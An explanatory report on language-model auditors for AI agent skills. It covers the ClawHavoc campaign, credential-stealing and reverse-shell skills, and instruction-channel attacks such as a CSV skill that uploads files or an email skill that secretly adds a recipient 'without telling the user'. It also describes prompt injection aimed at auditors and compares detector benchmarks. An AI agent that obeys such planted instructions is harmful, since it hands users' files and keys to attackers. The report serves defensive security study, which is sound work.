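# Using language models to audit agent skills and code for malicious content: accuracy, limits and false assurance

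## Agent skills and the malicious content found in them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and use the web on someone's behalf. An agent skill is a folder of instructions and supporting files that the agent loads to do a particular job, such as filling in a PDF form or summarising a spreadsheet. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. Other companies' agents adopted it, and within months strangers were sharing tens of thousands of skills on public sites, including some that steal passwords. Many people, and several of the sites, now have a language model they trust check skills before anyone installs them. Security specialists disagree about how much to rely on these checks. Some would rather control where skills come from, and others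 would confine a skill while it runs and watch what it does.

### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

The only file a skill must have is SKILL.md, a plain text file that opens with a name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. Agent Skills, the website of the open format, lists optional extras, including scripts, reference documents and templates. The agent loads a skill in three stages. When it starts, it reads only the name and description of each installed skill. When a task matches a description, it reads the whole of SKILL.md into its context, the text available to the model as it works. It then follows the instructions, opening other files or running scripts as needed.

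Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill for PDF documents. Its SKILL.md points to a second file about forms, which Claude opens only when there is a form to fill in. The folder also holds a Python script that extracts a form's fields, and Claude can run that script without reading it. This saves space in the context and gives the same result every time. But the agent may never look at the code it runs, so an audit beforehand may be the only time the code is read.

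A coding agent on a laptop can open whatever the user can open, because the user started it, and any script that the agent starts inherits the same access. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, a guide for administrators, rates bundled scripts a high concern for this reason. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing separates a skill from the agent's own authority, so a malicious skill can also act through accounts where the agent is already logged in. Because the user let the skill in, its author does not have to find a flaw in the system first, as an ordinary intruder would.

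People find skills on skill hubs, public sites where authors publish skills and users search for and install them. One of the best known is ClawHub, which serves users of OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people host themselves (The Hacker News, 2026). In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 distinct skills from three hubs and from the code-hosting site GitHub. Hubs differ in how much they control. ClawHub stores the skills it offers, while skills.sh indexes folders in other people's GitHub repositories. Most skills contained no scripts, even on ClawHub, where 44.1% included at least one, compared with 12% to 16% elsewhere.

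### Harm through code and harm through instructions

A skill without scripts can still do damage, because the agent acts on what it reads. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a code channel from an instruction channel.

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report finding a skill called math-calculator on a public hub. The skill carried its attack in code. Its description offered arithmetic, but its Python script also opened a reverse shell, a connection from the user's machine to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the user's machine.

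Yang and colleagues illustrate the instruction channel with a skill that summarises CSV files. Its steps are ordinary except for the last, which has the agent upload the file to an outside address for "validation". The skill needs no code for this because the agent uploads the file with its own tools.

An agent is less likely than a careful person to balk at that last step because, as *Cloak and Detonate* (2026) explains, it treats the text of a loaded skill as trusted instructions. An attacker can also split the attack between the channels by putting an instruction in SKILL.md to run a script that carries out the theft. Someone who reads only the text will see a routine instruction to run a helper program.

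### What auditors look for

Auditors most often look for obfuscated content, hidden shell commands and access to secrets. Auditing is hard mainly because all of these also appear in legitimate skills.

Obfuscated content is material that a computer can process but a person cannot easily read. A common method is Base64, an encoding that turns any data into a string of ordinary characters. The attacker encodes a command, and the skill decodes and runs it. Attackers can also hide instructions in HTML comments, which browsers do not display, or in invisible characters that a model still receives as text. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), part of a study of 35,878 skills, covers this kind of concealment. But Base64 is also a standard way to carry an image or a login header inside text, and authors leave themselves notes in comments. Yang and colleagues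 also found detectors flagging invisible spaces that concealed nothing.

A shell command is an instruction to the operating system. Auditors worry most about a single line that downloads a script from the internet and runs it immediately, because whoever controls the address decides what the script contains and can change it later. Attackers hide such lines in the middle of working code or under a heading about setup. Many legitimate programs are installed the same way, including SDKMAN, a tool that programmers use to manage their development kits. One detector that Yang and colleagues tested flagged SDKMAN's official installation command.

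Secrets are the keys, tokens and passwords that let a program act as a particular user. They are kept in predictable places, such as environment variables (settings that a program inherits when it starts), a file named .env, or the folder that holds a user's SSH keys for logging in to remote machines. A malicious script reads these secrets and sends them to an attacker. A legitimate skill that uses a paid service must also read its key, and it often looks in the same places, because Anthropic advises authors to keep keys in environment variables or a secure store, never in the skill itself. Yang and colleagues describe clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for its user, which a detector blocked for sending a key to the service that had issued it. Programs normally log in this way, so to tell a login from a theft, an auditor has to work out whose key it is and where it is going.

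### The ClawHavoc campaign

In early February 2026, the security company Koi (2026) published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi classified 341 of them (about 12%) as malicious and traced 335 of those to what looked like one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw bot, which runs on a language model, helped examine the skills, and the researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding.

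The ClawHavoc skills nearly all worked the same way. Each offered something people wanted, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a tool for summarising YouTube videos, and came with professional-looking documentation. The "Prerequisites" section said that the skill needed a helper program. Windows users got a link to an archive containing a program that could record keystrokes. The archive was locked with a password, which kept antivirus scanners from looking inside. Mac users got a link to a page with a command to paste into their terminal. The command displayed a plausible web address as a decoy, then decoded a Base64 string and fetched Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals sell on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer collects saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys.

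In this scheme, an auditor had only a paragraph of setup instructions and a link to examine, because the skill's folder never contained the malware. The instructions read much like those for any program that requires another.

The six remaining skills used other methods. Two appeared to be working search tools for the prediction market Polymarket, but each had a backdoor about 180 lines into the code that opened whenever the user ran a search. Another posed as a weather tool, read the file containing the secrets for the user's OpenClaw assistant and sent the contents to an outside address. By February 16, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824, including some fake security scanners. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, from August 2026, reports research by the security firm Zenity Labs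 on attackers who cloned skills and added code to steal credentials later. One family of these skills had reached 1.7 million downloads.

### How common malicious skills are

Koi's figures come from one hub in the weeks when attackers were flooding it. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues gathered a broader sample of 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two hubs that index skills on GitHub, and narrowed it down in steps.

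The researchers first searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns and used GPT-5.2 to check the instructions for hidden or manipulative directions. That left 4,287 candidates. They ran each one several times in an isolated container holding fake keys, with a 60-second limit, and recorded its network traffic and the files it touched. Of these candidates, 762 behaved suspiciously, for example by sending a fake key out of the container. Two of the researchers then reviewed those cases independently, and a skill counted as malicious only if both thought it at least probable. By that standard, 157 skills were malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools whose normal functions look suspicious, such as password managers and programs for testing network defences.

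A single actor was behind 85 of the 157 malicious skills, or 54.1%. This actor worked from a template, imitating a different brand each time and repeating the same 26 lines of text. The lines included a promise never to transmit the user's credentials, yet the skills also downloaded and ran a remote script. Totals from this collection therefore reflect this one actor as much as attackers in general. The study's title comes from a different kind of attack, in which the instructions in an email skill had the agent add a hidden recipient to outgoing messages without telling the user.

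Liu and colleagues also recorded where in each skill the problems were. Of 632 separate problems in the 157 skills, 532 were in SKILL.md and only about one in twelve was in a script file. They take this as a reason to concentrate on natural language. It is a good reason to read SKILL.md, but much of what they found there must have been commands. The most common problem, with 159 instances, was downloading and running remote code. Only 100 problems of any kind were outside SKILL.md, so at least 59 of those instances were in it.

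The figure of 157 malicious skills could be too low or too high. Liu and colleagues call it a lower bound, because a container that runs for a minute will miss anything designed to wait longer. They examined a sample of 413 candidates that had passed the container test and judged that 93.2% contained dormant triggers. If all such candidates were truly malicious, the total would be nearer 4,000. But the judgement about triggers rests on reading the code, and nobody saw them fire. Yang and colleagues reviewed the same 157 skills, confirmed only 95 as malicious and judged 34 of the others benign. The hubs removed all 157 after Liu and colleagues reported them, but this is weak evidence that all were malicious, because a hub has little to gain by keeping a skill that security researchers have reported.

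Yang and colleagues sort skills by intent and harm. A skill is *malicious* if its author designed it to compromise the user, whether or not it would succeed. It is *suspicious* if a reviewer cannot determine the intent, as with unexplained hidden instructions. A *risky* skill has a legitimate purpose but behaves in a way that could do harm, such as handling a password carelessly. A *benign* skill has a legitimate purpose and no harmful behaviour that the reviewer could identify. Liu and colleagues had also required signs of deliberate abuse. The two teams used similar definitions and both had the files, but they still disagreed on 62 of 157 skills, so an auditor's score on such material can be no more certain than the labels used to calculate it.

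The base rate, the share of all skills that are malicious before any audit, therefore varies widely depending on where and when the skills were collected and who judged them. Unit 42 cites an estimate by Bitdefender, another security firm, that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks were malicious. The 95 malicious skills that Yang and colleagues confirmed are about 0.1% of the original collection. Palmer (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* that the security company ESET examined 900,000 skills, and that the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026. The later figure is roughly 0.3% of the skills examined.

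Counts of flagged skills are a poor substitute for these estimates. When Holzbauer and colleagues examined ClawHub, scanners there had marked 46.8% of its skills as suspect. The researchers compared 2,887 flagged cases with their surrounding GitHub projects and found only 15 suspicious.

### How to score an auditor

Researchers score an auditor by testing it on skills they have already labelled and counting its verdicts. Yang and colleagues got the counts below by running skill-vetter, a set of audit instructions for a coding agent, on the model Qwen3.6. It had the best overall score of any detector they tried.

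| | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 822 | 62 |
| Benign skills | 37 | 552 |

*Recall* is the share of malicious skills that the auditor blocks, here 822 of 884, or 93.0%. The remaining 7.0% is the *miss rate*. The *false-positive rate* is the share of benign skills that it blocks, 37 of 589, or 6.3%. *Precision* is the share of blocked skills that are malicious, 822 of 859, or 95.7%.

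*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.943 here. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values, so high precision cannot make up for poor recall. In these tests, ClawHub's own rule-based scanner blocked no benign skills, which gave it perfect precision, but it caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones and its F1 was 0.139.

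In this test 60% of the skills were malicious, a far higher share than the worst estimates for a real hub. Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on that share, but precision and F1 do, so the same auditor's precision would be much lower on a hub where malicious skills are rare. Yang and colleagues also left risky and suspicious skills out of the test, so its scores apply only to skills that human reviewers or the makers of the test sets had labelled malicious or benign.

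## How a language model audits a skill

Before a model can judge a skill, someone has to decide which files it will see, what it should look for and how serious a problem must be to stop an installation. Auditing tools differ on all three, so the same model can block a skill in one and pass it in another.

### From a folder of files to a verdict

An audit starts by collecting the skill's files. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditor built at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Its software first maps the folder, noting installation scripts, outside web addresses and any other software the skill needs, so that the model doesn't have to search through one long text. Some files can't be read as text. The networking company Cisco says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that its scanner unpacks ZIP and TAR archives and can compare program files with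 VirusTotal's database of known malware.

A model can take in only so much text at once, and long texts cost more to process, so auditing software leaves out or shortens whatever exceeds its limits. An attacker can exploit this by putting the harmful part in an oversized file. Yang and colleagues describe a skill called omnicogg that escaped SkillSpector, NVIDIA's auditor, because the file containing the attack was too large to scan. Cisco's scanner reports a high-severity finding when it could analyse too little of a skill. This is cautious, but it also blocks harmless skills that the scanner could not fully read.

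The prompt then combines the skill's text with instructions on what to look for. Yang, Zheng and colleagues call their approach "Prompt-as-Rule" because it uses rules written in ordinary language instead of the fixed patterns of static rules. Each rule defines a problem, describes the code that signals it and lists when the model should not report it. These exceptions take up a large part of every rule because they think a language model's main fault as an auditor is reporting too much.

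The model returns a list of findings, each typically giving the location and type of the problem, an explanation and a severity. Cisco defines a critical finding as active exploitation or direct theft of data, established with high confidence. A high finding means strong signs of malicious intent or a dangerous capability, and a medium one means a suspicious pattern that somebody should investigate. Because a dangerous capability is enough for a high rating, a legitimate password manager could receive the same rating as a program that steals passwords.

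Many auditors then review the findings, usually by calling a model again, to remove false alarms and merge duplicates. Last, a blocking rule, often simple arithmetic, turns the remaining findings into a verdict. For example, it may block any skill with a high-severity finding, or any skill whose findings add up to a certain score. A malicious skill can therefore pass even when the model spots the attack and describes it correctly, because the model rated the attack as medium severity.

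### Four working designs

Yang and colleagues tested four auditors that use a language model, three of which are run by skill hubs. ClawHub uses SkillSpector and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard alongside its own rule-based scanner, and skillmd.com uses SkillSpector and Cisco's skill-scanner. Users install the fourth auditor, skill-vetter, themselves. Among other hubs, skills.sh relies on outside services whose workings are not public, and SkillsMP and skills.rest had no scanner.

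**skill-scanner** sends everything to the model in a single prompt. It also applies static rules and a data-flow analysis, which follows a value through the code, for example from a password file to a network request. It then merges the two sets of findings, keeping the higher severity where they overlap. The model can add a finding or raise its severity, but it cannot remove one that came from a rule. skill-scanner blocks a skill if any finding is high or critical, so a false alarm from a rule can block a skill that the model classifies as harmless. Cisco offers an optional second pass that filters out likely false alarms, but Yang and colleagues did not use it. The scanner labels a skill that passes "is_safe", but according to the documentation for Cisco's *Skill Scanner*, the label means only that there were no high or critical findings.

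NVIDIA's SkillSpector divides the work among specialised analysers. Its static rules cover 64 patterns, according to its documentation. Three analysers that use a language model then inspect each file for problems such as a mismatch between what a skill claims to do and what it does. In a second pass, a model reviews all the findings, including those from the static rules. It discards any that it cannot confirm with a confidence of at least 0.6, so a skill that the rules alone would have blocked can pass.

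SkillSpector scores the skill by adding 50 points for each remaining critical finding, 25 for each high one, 10 for each medium one and 5 for each low one. It multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill contains executable scripts. A score of 51 or more means "do not install", and a score from 21 to 50 means "caution".

AI-Infra-Guard uses an agent that investigates the skill in stages. In the collection stage, the agent reads and searches files to learn what the project is. In the audit stage, it compares the behaviour described in SKILL.md with the code, decoding obfuscated content where necessary. In the review stage, it considers whether each suspected attack is feasible, removes false alarms and merges duplicates. The agent uses static patterns, such as a script reading the folder of SSH keys, only to decide where to look, and does not count a match as a finding.

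AI-Infra-Guard starts from a score of 100 and subtracts a penalty for each finding. It does not include a recommendation on whether to install the skill, so Yang and colleagues treated a score of 60 or less as a block. One high-severity finding or two medium-severity ones are enough to lower the score that far. AI-Infra-Guard's developers prefer to sort skills into normal, suspicious and malicious, because the intent behind a dangerous pattern is often unclear.

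**skill-vetter** is a skill that contains only instructions for a coding agent, with no code. In *Skill Vetter*, spclaudehome instructs the agent to ask where a skill came from, read every file and check for 14 warning signs. The agent then considers whether the skill's permissions fit its purpose, assigns a risk level and chooses among "safe to install", "install with caution" and "do not install". It has to weigh the warning signs itself because the instructions don't include a score. Yang and colleagues counted only "do not install" as a block.

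### What an audit costs

Language models process text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and companies charge by the token. Yang and colleagues measured how many tokens several models used per skill on average. The table compares Qwen3.6, a small model they ran on their own machines, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which they used through a paid service. They estimated the cost of both from the prices on OpenRouter, which gives access to many models.

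| Auditor | Model | Tokens | Seconds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | Qwen3.6 | 11,300 | 69 | $0.0004 |
| skill-scanner | GPT-5.4 | 8,200 | 22 | $0.03 |
| SkillSpector | Qwen3.6 | 73,200 | 160 | $0.003 |
| SkillSpector | GPT-5.4 | 49,300 | 21 | $0.16 |
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 95,400 | 78 | $0.001 |
| skill-vetter | GPT-5.4 | 175,600 | 70 | $0.51 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Qwen3.6 | 306,200 | 116 | $0.005 |
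| AI-Infra-Guard | GPT-5.4 | 169,500 | 110 | $0.55 |

skill-scanner uses the fewest tokens because it asks the model only once. The others call it repeatedly to inspect files or review findings. The times depend partly on the hardware and settings. With Qwen3.6, for example, Yang and colleagues had to turn off the model's step-by-step reasoning for AI-Infra-Guard, because a single audit otherwise took more than 1,000 seconds. Static rules alone need no tokens and took between a twentieth of a second and 25 seconds.

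Even the most expensive audit here costs about 55 cents and takes under two minutes per skill, but a hub has to audit its whole catalogue. Yang and colleagues collected 85,130 skills from ClawHub. At these rates, auditing each of them once would cost about $34 using skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 and about $47,000 using AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4, and the hub would have to pay again for every new version. Spending more did not improve accuracy in their tests.

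### A weather tool that reads a key file

Suppose someone publishes a skill called city-forecast. Its SKILL.md has instructions for the agent to run a script with the name of a city and report the weather. The script reads the value of WEATHER_KEY from the .env file in the user's project folder and sends it, along with the city's name, to forecast-relay.example. SKILL.md doesn't mention the key or the address.

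The main finding is that the skill reads a secret and sends it to an outside server without telling the user. Static rules might report this as two problems. NVIDIA lists "Credential Access" for reading keys or passwords and "File Read to Network Exfiltration" for sending a file's contents out, and rates both high.

As with clawcall, this is an ordinary login if the server belongs to the service that issued the key, but theft if the skill's author is collecting keys, and nothing in the folder shows which it is. It would be more clearly theft if the script sent the whole file, as the fake weather tool in Koi's audit did.

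One model might rate the city-forecast finding medium because the script takes only one value and its label fits the skill's purpose. Another might rate it high because the address is unfamiliar and SKILL.md doesn't mention it. Cisco's definitions would support either rating. The table shows what would follow if these were the only findings left after review.

| Auditor | One medium finding | One high finding | Two high findings |
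|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | Pass | Block | Block |
| SkillSpector | Pass (13 points) | Caution (32.5 points) | Block (65 points) |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Pass | Block | Block |

SkillSpector's verdict could depend on whether the review leaves one high-severity finding or two, even though both findings describe the same transfer. These scores follow NVIDIA's published formula, but the software may not score every skill exactly this way. The sample report in NVIDIA's documentation gives 78 points to a skill with a script and two high-severity findings, while the formula gives 65.

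NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* is also stricter than the company's own tool, SkillSpector. It recommends holding back any skill with a high or critical finding until somebody has fixed the problem or formally accepted the risk. A single high finding would therefore block the city-forecast skill, whereas SkillSpector would only recommend caution.

The instructions in skill-vetter are inconsistent. spclaudehome tells the agent to reject immediately any skill that touches credential files or sends data to external servers. But the guide to risk levels gives weather tools as an example of low risk, which needs only a basic review, and puts credentials under high risk, which needs a person's approval. An agent could cite the instructions to justify any of these outcomes.

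Some real cases are much clearer. Yang and colleagues describe a skill called evilweather that looked up the weather but also added an SSH key to the list of keys allowed to log in to the user's machine, which a weather lookup doesn't require. SkillSpector had a static rule for detecting this, but skill-scanner did not.

### What it means to trust the auditor

Calling an auditing model such as Claude or GPT-5.4 "trusted" means only that its user assumes its maker did not build it to let an attacker's malware through. The model can still misread code, be misled by a false explanation or never receive the file that matters.

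A language model can also give different answers about the same skill. Yang and colleagues cite measurements in which skill-scanner changed its verdict on 14% of skills across five runs, even with the model's randomness set to zero. Cisco offers a setting that runs the model several times and keeps only the findings that most runs report. This removes many false alarms but would also discard a real attack that the model noticed in only one run out of three.

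A user who trusts the model still has reason to doubt the rest of the auditor. Installing skill-vetter gives the user's agent instructions written by a stranger, and attackers have already disguised malicious skills as security scanners.

The auditor also has to read text that an attacker may have written to mislead it. A comment in a script might tell the auditor that a security team has already approved the file. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone places text where a model will read it, hoping the model will follow it as an instruction. The auditor should treat everything in the folder as data to examine, never as instructions to follow. That is hard with a skill because SKILL.md consists largely of instructions to an agent, and the auditor has to work out what would happen if an agent obeyed them, without obeying them itself.

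AI-Infra-Guard prompts the model never to follow instructions in the files it audits, including instructions to drop a finding or stop early. Yang, Zheng and colleagues also designed the software so that text from a file cannot add tasks or end the audit. Even so, in one case that Yang and colleagues examined, AI-Infra-Guard dismissed a prompt-injection finding because it treated SKILL.md as trusted instructions.

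A prompt cannot guarantee that the model will resist an attacker's instructions, so it is safer to limit what the model can do. If an attacker gains control of a model that can only read the skill's folder, the worst outcome is a wrong verdict. If the model can also run commands and reach the network, the attacker could make it run the malware or send out the user's keys during the audit.

AI-Infra-Guard never runs the skill and cannot open files outside the skill's folder. When Yang and colleagues tested skill-vetter in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they let the agent read and search files but not run commands, edit files or use the web. skill-vetter sets no such limits. ClawHub audited a copy of skill-vetter, noted that its instructions do not explicitly forbid running downloaded scripts, and recommended inspecting files only as text.

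Without network access, a model cannot inspect what a download link delivers. It also cannot check an author's reputation, which is the first step in skill-vetter's instructions. Ordinary software can do some of this work and pass the results to the model. AI-Infra-Guard, for example, looks up suspicious links and files in Tencent's threat database.

### Asking one's own assistant

A simpler way to audit a skill is for users to download it and ask their usual assistant whether it is safe. The assistant then chooses which files to open and when to stop. It has no agreed severity scale or blocking rule unless the user supplies one, so the user may get a few paragraphs of opinion and have to judge how serious any problems are and whether to install the skill. A coding agent on the user's laptop also keeps its usual access, including the ability to run commands and use the web, which is more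 than an auditor should have.

The user can reduce these problems by keeping the skill's folder out of the agent's installed skills until the check is over, and by not letting the assistant run commands or use the web. It also helps to ask for specific facts, such as which files the assistant read, which secrets the skill uses and where it sends data.

Anthropic's published checklist for administrators could serve as a more detailed request. Reviewers read everything in the folder, list every command the skill asks Claude to run and look for instructions to hide actions from the user. They also consider what a skill could do by combining its abilities, especially reading files and using the network, as city-forecast does. Finally, they run the scripts in an isolated environment to check that they work as described, which an assistant that can only read files cannot do.

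Anthropic also offers companies on its Enterprise plan an automated check of skills. When someone uploads or edits a skill, Claude reviews it and returns "pass", "warn" or "fail", which Anthropic says usually takes one to two minutes. Skills that fail are blocked unless an authorized person allows them, and skills with a warning remain available behind a notice. The check does not cover skills added before the company turned it on or skills uploaded through Anthropic's API.

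The makers of these tools acknowledge the tools' limits. Anthropic tells companies to use automated scanning to supplement its checklist, not replace it. Cisco calls human review essential and advises a manual code review for high-risk uses, even after a clean scan. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* guide for ClawHub users describes audits as strong signals but not guarantees. NVIDIA warns that SkillSpector cannot read text in images, analyse compiled or encrypted code, or observe what a skill does when it runs. It may also miss attacks written in languages other than English, according to NVIDIA.

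For individual users, Anthropic recommends installing skills only from trusted sources and thoroughly auditing any that come from elsewhere.

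## The case for auditing with a language model

A skill hub exists to publish work by strangers, so it can't follow the advice to install only from trusted sources. By April 2026, ClawHub had grown from fewer than 2,000 skills to more than 50,000 in 90 days, according to *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* (2026), a post by Tencent Zhuque Lab, the security group that develops AI-Infra-Guard. Few hubs could hire enough people to read that many. Companies that build auditing tools argue that a language model can read them all and understand enough to catch attacks that static rules miss.

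Yang, Zheng and colleagues, who built AI-Infra-Guard, say an auditor's main job is to compare what a skill does with its stated purpose. A static rule treats every skill that reads a .env file the same way, while a model can assess whether the skill's purpose requires it. A model can also detect a harmful instruction that contains no code, such as the "validation" step in the CSV skill described earlier.

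*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a real attack of this kind. The skill offered to analyse stocks, and its text instructed the agent to send every request through a particular proxy, a server that relays traffic. Whoever ran the proxy could read the user's queries and alter the answers. The skill did this with one line of configuration, without running a shell command or opening a file.

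The builders also argue that a hub can use a small model to audit its whole catalogue for tens of dollars. Because the rules are written in ordinary language, Yang, Zheng and colleagues expect a better model to improve the audit without any change to the rules.

### Six detectors compared

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues tested six detectors on the same skills: the four auditors described earlier, plus ClawHub's own scanner and skillscan-security, both of which use only static rules. No hub runs skill-vetter or skillscan-security, but both had done well on earlier benchmarks. The researchers ran skill-scanner and SkillSpector with and without a language model to see what the model added.

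The test had 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven datasets. Only 243 of the malicious skills came from real hubs, and researchers had constructed the other 643 for testing. Yang and colleagues checked the labels of the real skills by hand and kept the original labels of the constructed ones. Besides Qwen3.6 and GPT-5.4, they used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another model they could run on their own machines. The rates below leave out the few audits that ended in an error.

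| Detector | Model | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own scanner | None | 7.4% | 0.0% | 0.139 |
| skillscan-security | None | 85.1% | 50.4% | 0.771 |
| skill-scanner | None | 36.1% | 12.0% | 0.501 |
| skill-scanner | Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% | 0.919 |
| skill-scanner | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 94.1% | 17.6% | 0.914 |
| skill-scanner | GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 16.6% | 0.885 |
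| SkillSpector | None | 52.0% | 17.3% | 0.636 |
| SkillSpector | Qwen3.6 | 68.7% | 7.0% | 0.793 |
| SkillSpector | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.8% | 10.3% | 0.890 |
| SkillSpector | GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% | 0.902 |
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 0.943 |
| skill-vetter | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 92.4% | 7.1% | 0.938 |
| skill-vetter | GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% | 0.879 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Qwen3.6 | 87.5% | 13.6% | 0.891 |
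| AI-Infra-Guard | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.8% | 7.3% | 0.864 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% | 0.898 |

The best detector overall was skill-vetter with Qwen3.6. Skill-scanner, also with Qwen3.6, was the best of the detectors that hubs use. Skill-scanner missed fewer malicious skills than skill-vetter (43 compared with 62) but blocked almost three times as many harmless ones (105 compared with 37). A hub with people to check every blocked skill might therefore prefer skill-scanner, but a hub that blocks skills automatically would wrongly block far fewer authors' skills with skill-vetter.

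These scores measure detectors that hubs use, not the hubs themselves. Yang and colleagues chose the models and settings, and a hub may run the same software with a different model or with static rules alone.

The clearest evidence for auditing with a language model is how much adding one improved skill-scanner. Its static rules alone caught 36.1% of the malicious skills. With a model added, it caught between 88.1% and 95.1%, while its false-positive rate rose only from 12.0% to at most 17.8%. SkillSpector's detection rate also improved, from 52.0% to between 68.7% and 94.2%. Because SkillSpector lets the model discard findings, two of the three models also reduced its false positives, though GPT-5.4 increased them.

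Using rules alone, skillscan-security reached high recall but blocked half of the harmless skills. Every combination that included a model scored higher on F1 than every rule-only detector. Scores were lower and varied more on the two datasets of real skills than on the constructed ones.

### Attacks written in ordinary language

The gain was largest for attacks written in ordinary language, which make up most of the attacks in the Open Agent Security Benchmark, one of the seven datasets. The benchmark has 93 malicious and 68 benign skills, each a single SKILL.md file. The static rules in skill-scanner caught 7 of the malicious skills (7.5%). With Qwen3.6 added, the scanner caught 90 (96.8%), and its F1 of 0.984 implies that it blocked none of the benign ones. With either of the other two models, it caught 95.7%.

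The results were similar on Skill-Inject, a dataset made by inserting harmful lines into working skills. Skill-scanner caught none of the 100 malicious skills without a language model and between 81 and 85 with one.

Rules can detect some malicious prose. By matching suspicious phrases, skillscan-security caught 53.8% of the malicious skills in the Open Agent Security Benchmark. But an attacker can word the same instruction in many ways, and a list of phrases covers only the wordings somebody has thought of.

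In *SkillLite*, Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to consider a skill's purpose. They built an auditor for small models that people can run on their own machines, which keeps private code away from outside companies. Conventional program analysis first collects suspicious behaviour from the skill's files. The model then reads SKILL.md to work out the skill's purpose and the abilities it should need, and judges the suspicious behaviour in light of that purpose.

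With a small version of Google's Gemma 4, this auditor caught 96.1% of 2,863 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5.0% of 1,643 benign ones. When Ou and colleagues removed the step that works out the skill's purpose, recall fell to 29.2%, which supports the argument that an auditor needs to know what a skill is for. Recall fell almost as far, to 32.6%, when they removed the program analysis, so the small model also needed ordinary software to find the evidence. The complete auditor caught 73.7% of malicious skills collected from real hubs.

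### Improving an auditor by editing its prompt

Because skill-vetter consists of written instructions, anyone can change how it works by editing them. Yang and colleagues studied the detectors' mistakes and added two passages to skill-vetter's instructions. One tells the model not to dismiss an attack it has identified just because the skill contains no code or the harm would come later. The other tells it to look for evidence in the files before rejecting a skill, and not to reject one just because someone could conceivably misuse it.

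They then compared the old and new instructions on skills they had not used before. These included 150 malicious and 150 benign skills from each of two familiar benchmarks, MalSkillBench and SkillTrustBench. They also included 154 malicious and 112 benign skills from SkillSafetyBench, which they had not used in their study of mistakes. The table shows the average F1 over three runs, before and after the change.

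| Test set | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | 0.878 → 0.905 | 0.867 → 0.933 | 0.784 → 0.950 |
| SkillTrustBench | 0.952 → 0.966 | 0.962 → 0.971 | 0.846 → 0.946 |
| SkillSafetyBench | 0.445 → 0.402 | 0.496 → 0.723 | 0.772 → 0.877 |

The new instructions improved F1 in eight of the nine settings. They helped GPT-5.4 most on MalSkillBench, where the average number of harmless skills it blocked fell from 66 of 150 to about 9. It also missed fewer malicious skills. In the main comparison, skill-vetter had a false-positive rate of 30.8% with GPT-5.4, the highest of any combination with a model. Much of that was probably due to the original instructions rather than any inability of the model to tell harmless skills from malicious ones.

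SkillSafetyBench is the stricter test, because the researchers had not written the new prompt passages to fix mistakes made on it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 both improved substantially on it. Qwen3.6, which had the best score in the main comparison, got slightly worse and missed about 114 of the 154 malicious skills. Editing the prompt can therefore bring large gains at almost no cost, but a hub would have to test the edit with the model it uses.

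### Tencent's results and outside tests of the same auditor

The highest published scores come from Tencent. Its Zhuque Lab and researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, released SkillTrustBench in June 2026. They built its 5,520 test cases from 62,652 real skills, adding attacks to some of them. The lab included harmless skills that look dangerous, such as system administration tools that must run shell commands, because otherwise an auditor that flagged every shell command would score well.

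The public scores use 556 of these cases, of which 285 are malicious, 105 suspicious and 166 normal. On Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard*, an auditor gets credit for flagging either a malicious or a suspicious skill, so recall here is the share of malicious and suspicious skills that it flags.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues ran AI-Infra-Guard on this test with nine models. With Claude Opus 4.6, it missed one of the 390 malicious skills, a recall of 99.7%, and wrongly flagged 6.6% of the normal skills. The Chinese model GLM 5.1 did almost as well for less than a tenth of the cost. Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged fewer skills, with a recall of 96.4% and a false-positive rate of 1.2%.

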